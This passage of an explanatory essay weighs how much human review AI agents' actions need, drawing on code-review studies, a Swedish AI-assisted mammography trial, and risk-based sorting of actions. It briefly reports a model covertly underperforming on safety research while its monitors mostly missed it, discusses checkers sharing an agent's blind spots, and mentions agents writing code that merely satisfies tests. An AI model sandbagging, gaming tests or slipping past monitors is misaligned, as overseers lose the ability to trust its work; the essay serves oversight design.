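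Developers have to spend time on those alarms. *Automated Code Review in Practice* (Cihan et al., 2024) studied an AI reviewer in three industrial projects. Developers resolved 73.8% of its comments, but the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. The change varied between projects, and a resolved comment doesn't necessarily identify a real fault.

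Both studies used models from 2024, and current models probably find more. But AI reviews don't necessarily reduce human effort or help people find serious faults. Maintainers of projects that adopted Copilot as a reviewer then reviewed more pull requests themselves. In the study by Tufano and colleagues, developers who started from an AI review found more minor issues but didn't find a larger number of serious ones.

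An AI reviewer saves effort if people use its results to choose which changes to read. Suppose a team receives 50 pull requests a day and one contains a serious fault. The AI flags 80% of faulty changes and 10% of sound ones, or 5.7 changes a day on average. If people spend 42 minutes on each change they read and catch 60% of the faults they see, reading only the flagged changes takes about 4 hours a day instead of the 35 needed to read everything, and they catch 0.48 faults a day instead of 0.6. But the AI misses an average of 0.2 faults a day, and nobody reads those changes, so a person should review high-risk changes even when the AI finds nothing.

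### A randomised trial in breast screening

A Swedish breast-screening trial tested the use of AI to decide how many radiologists should read each examination. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. In AI-supported screening, an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

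In an earlier analysis, Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results, including interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
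| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, and the full results showed no increase in the false alarm rate. Interval cancers are an important test because some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the margin of error runs from about 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore gives good evidence that the new arrangement didn't miss many more dangerous cancers, but doesn't establish that it missed fewer.

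This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of teams that chose their own methods. It supports giving risky items a second reader and other items only one. A software team with a two-person rule could do the same. If the AI sent 10% of its 50 daily pull requests to a second reader, the team would need 55 readings a day instead of 100.

The trial doesn't support leaving the other changes unread, because at least one radiologist looked at every woman's mammograms. It also can't separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks on the images. The researchers could count the cancers that screening had missed, but a software company may never discover that an agent's change slightly miscalculated a tax bill.

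### Blind spots, sorting errors and lost skill

An AI checker may miss the same mistakes as the agent whose work it checks. A coding agent and its reviewer may be versions of the same model and accept the same wrong assumption, whereas the radiologists' AI hadn't produced the mammograms. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its monitors mostly missed a model covertly doing worse work on some safety research tasks.

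Using a different model as the checker may help, though models trained on similar material can still make similar mistakes. Another option is to give the checker different information. With the original tax rules, for example, it can catch an error that it would miss if it saw only the agent's explanation and tests. For the most harmful actions, an organisation shouldn't rely on a checker's judgement. A login without permission to delete the database prevents deletion even if the agent and the checker both approve it.

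Sorting can also fail, and a dangerous action may then get no human review. Suppose three of the day's 500 actions could do lasting damage, one in each of the three restricted classes. The ban stops the first, the automatic check has an 83% chance of stopping the second, and a careful person has a 60% chance of stopping the third. On average, 0.57 dangerous actions would get through each day. A tired person who reviews all 500 actions and stops 15% of the dangerous ones would let 2.55 through.

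Suppose the company mistakenly puts some of these actions in the "run freely" class, and isolation fails to contain them. It could misplace about 80% before the results became as bad as the tired reviewer's. But if people could review all 500 actions and still stop 60%, sorting would become the worse choice once about 26% were misplaced. The argument for sorting therefore depends on how poorly people perform when they review everything, which a company can measure.

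The company can reduce sorting errors by putting unfamiliar actions in a stricter class until someone has examined them. The random sample of unreviewed actions also helps reveal common mistakes, although it will seldom contain a rare one. After every incident, someone should ask whether the action was in the right class, as well as why the agent took it.

Mitchell and colleagues' objection about skill is harder to answer. A reviewer who sees only 15 actions a day gets the hardest decisions but little of the ordinary work that teaches people how to make them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, which should help. Risk-based review frees 219 minutes a day in the example, so the reviewer could spend an hour writing code unaided and still have more than two and a half hours left. A company that uses none of the saved time for practice will look more efficient for a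 while, but may later find that nobody can judge the important changes.

### How much people should read

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for advice on securing AI agents in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Microsoft argued that human reviewers should see only higher-impact or uncertain actions. Anthropic (2026) and Perplexity's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) both identified approval fatigue as a weakness of asking people to confirm actions. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and agents, also argued that many security mechanisms suit agents poorly because engineers designed them for more predictable software.

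All three companies sell agents and would benefit if customers used them with fewer interruptions, but the same ideas appear across the other responses. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists the most common requests, which include narrow permissions, fixed rules enforced by software, monitoring with rollback, and human oversight matched to risk. It also reports Princeton's argument that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%. If that applied to each action, an agent taking 500 actions a day would fail on average once every two days at the lower figure and once every 200 days at the higher one.

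Some developers still want a person to read every line of code. LLVM and the Linux kernel require this of contributors who use AI, partly because maintainers will be responsible for the code for years. These projects can also accept the slower pace because they don't need every change an agent could produce. An agent can still run tests freely in an isolated environment under this approach, since reading the finished code is a separate step.

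Other teams merge code without reading it. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software without even looking at the code*, Willison (2026) describes a team at a security company whose rules forbid people from writing or reviewing code. The team writes scenarios describing what the software should do, keeps them where the coding agents can't see them, and tests the software on simulated copies of services such as Slack. Hiding the scenarios makes it harder for an agent to write code that merely satisfies the tests. But someone still has to think of the right scenarios. If none of them includes an order with a discount, software that miscalculates tax on discounted orders can pass them all.

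That team chose its substitute for review in advance. The company that doubled its output also let more code through unread, but because its reviewers couldn't keep up. Merging unread code is easiest to defend when tests would reveal a fault, a staged release would limit its effects, and someone could undo them. A change to how customers' tax is calculated may meet none of those conditions, so a person who knows the tax rules should read it.
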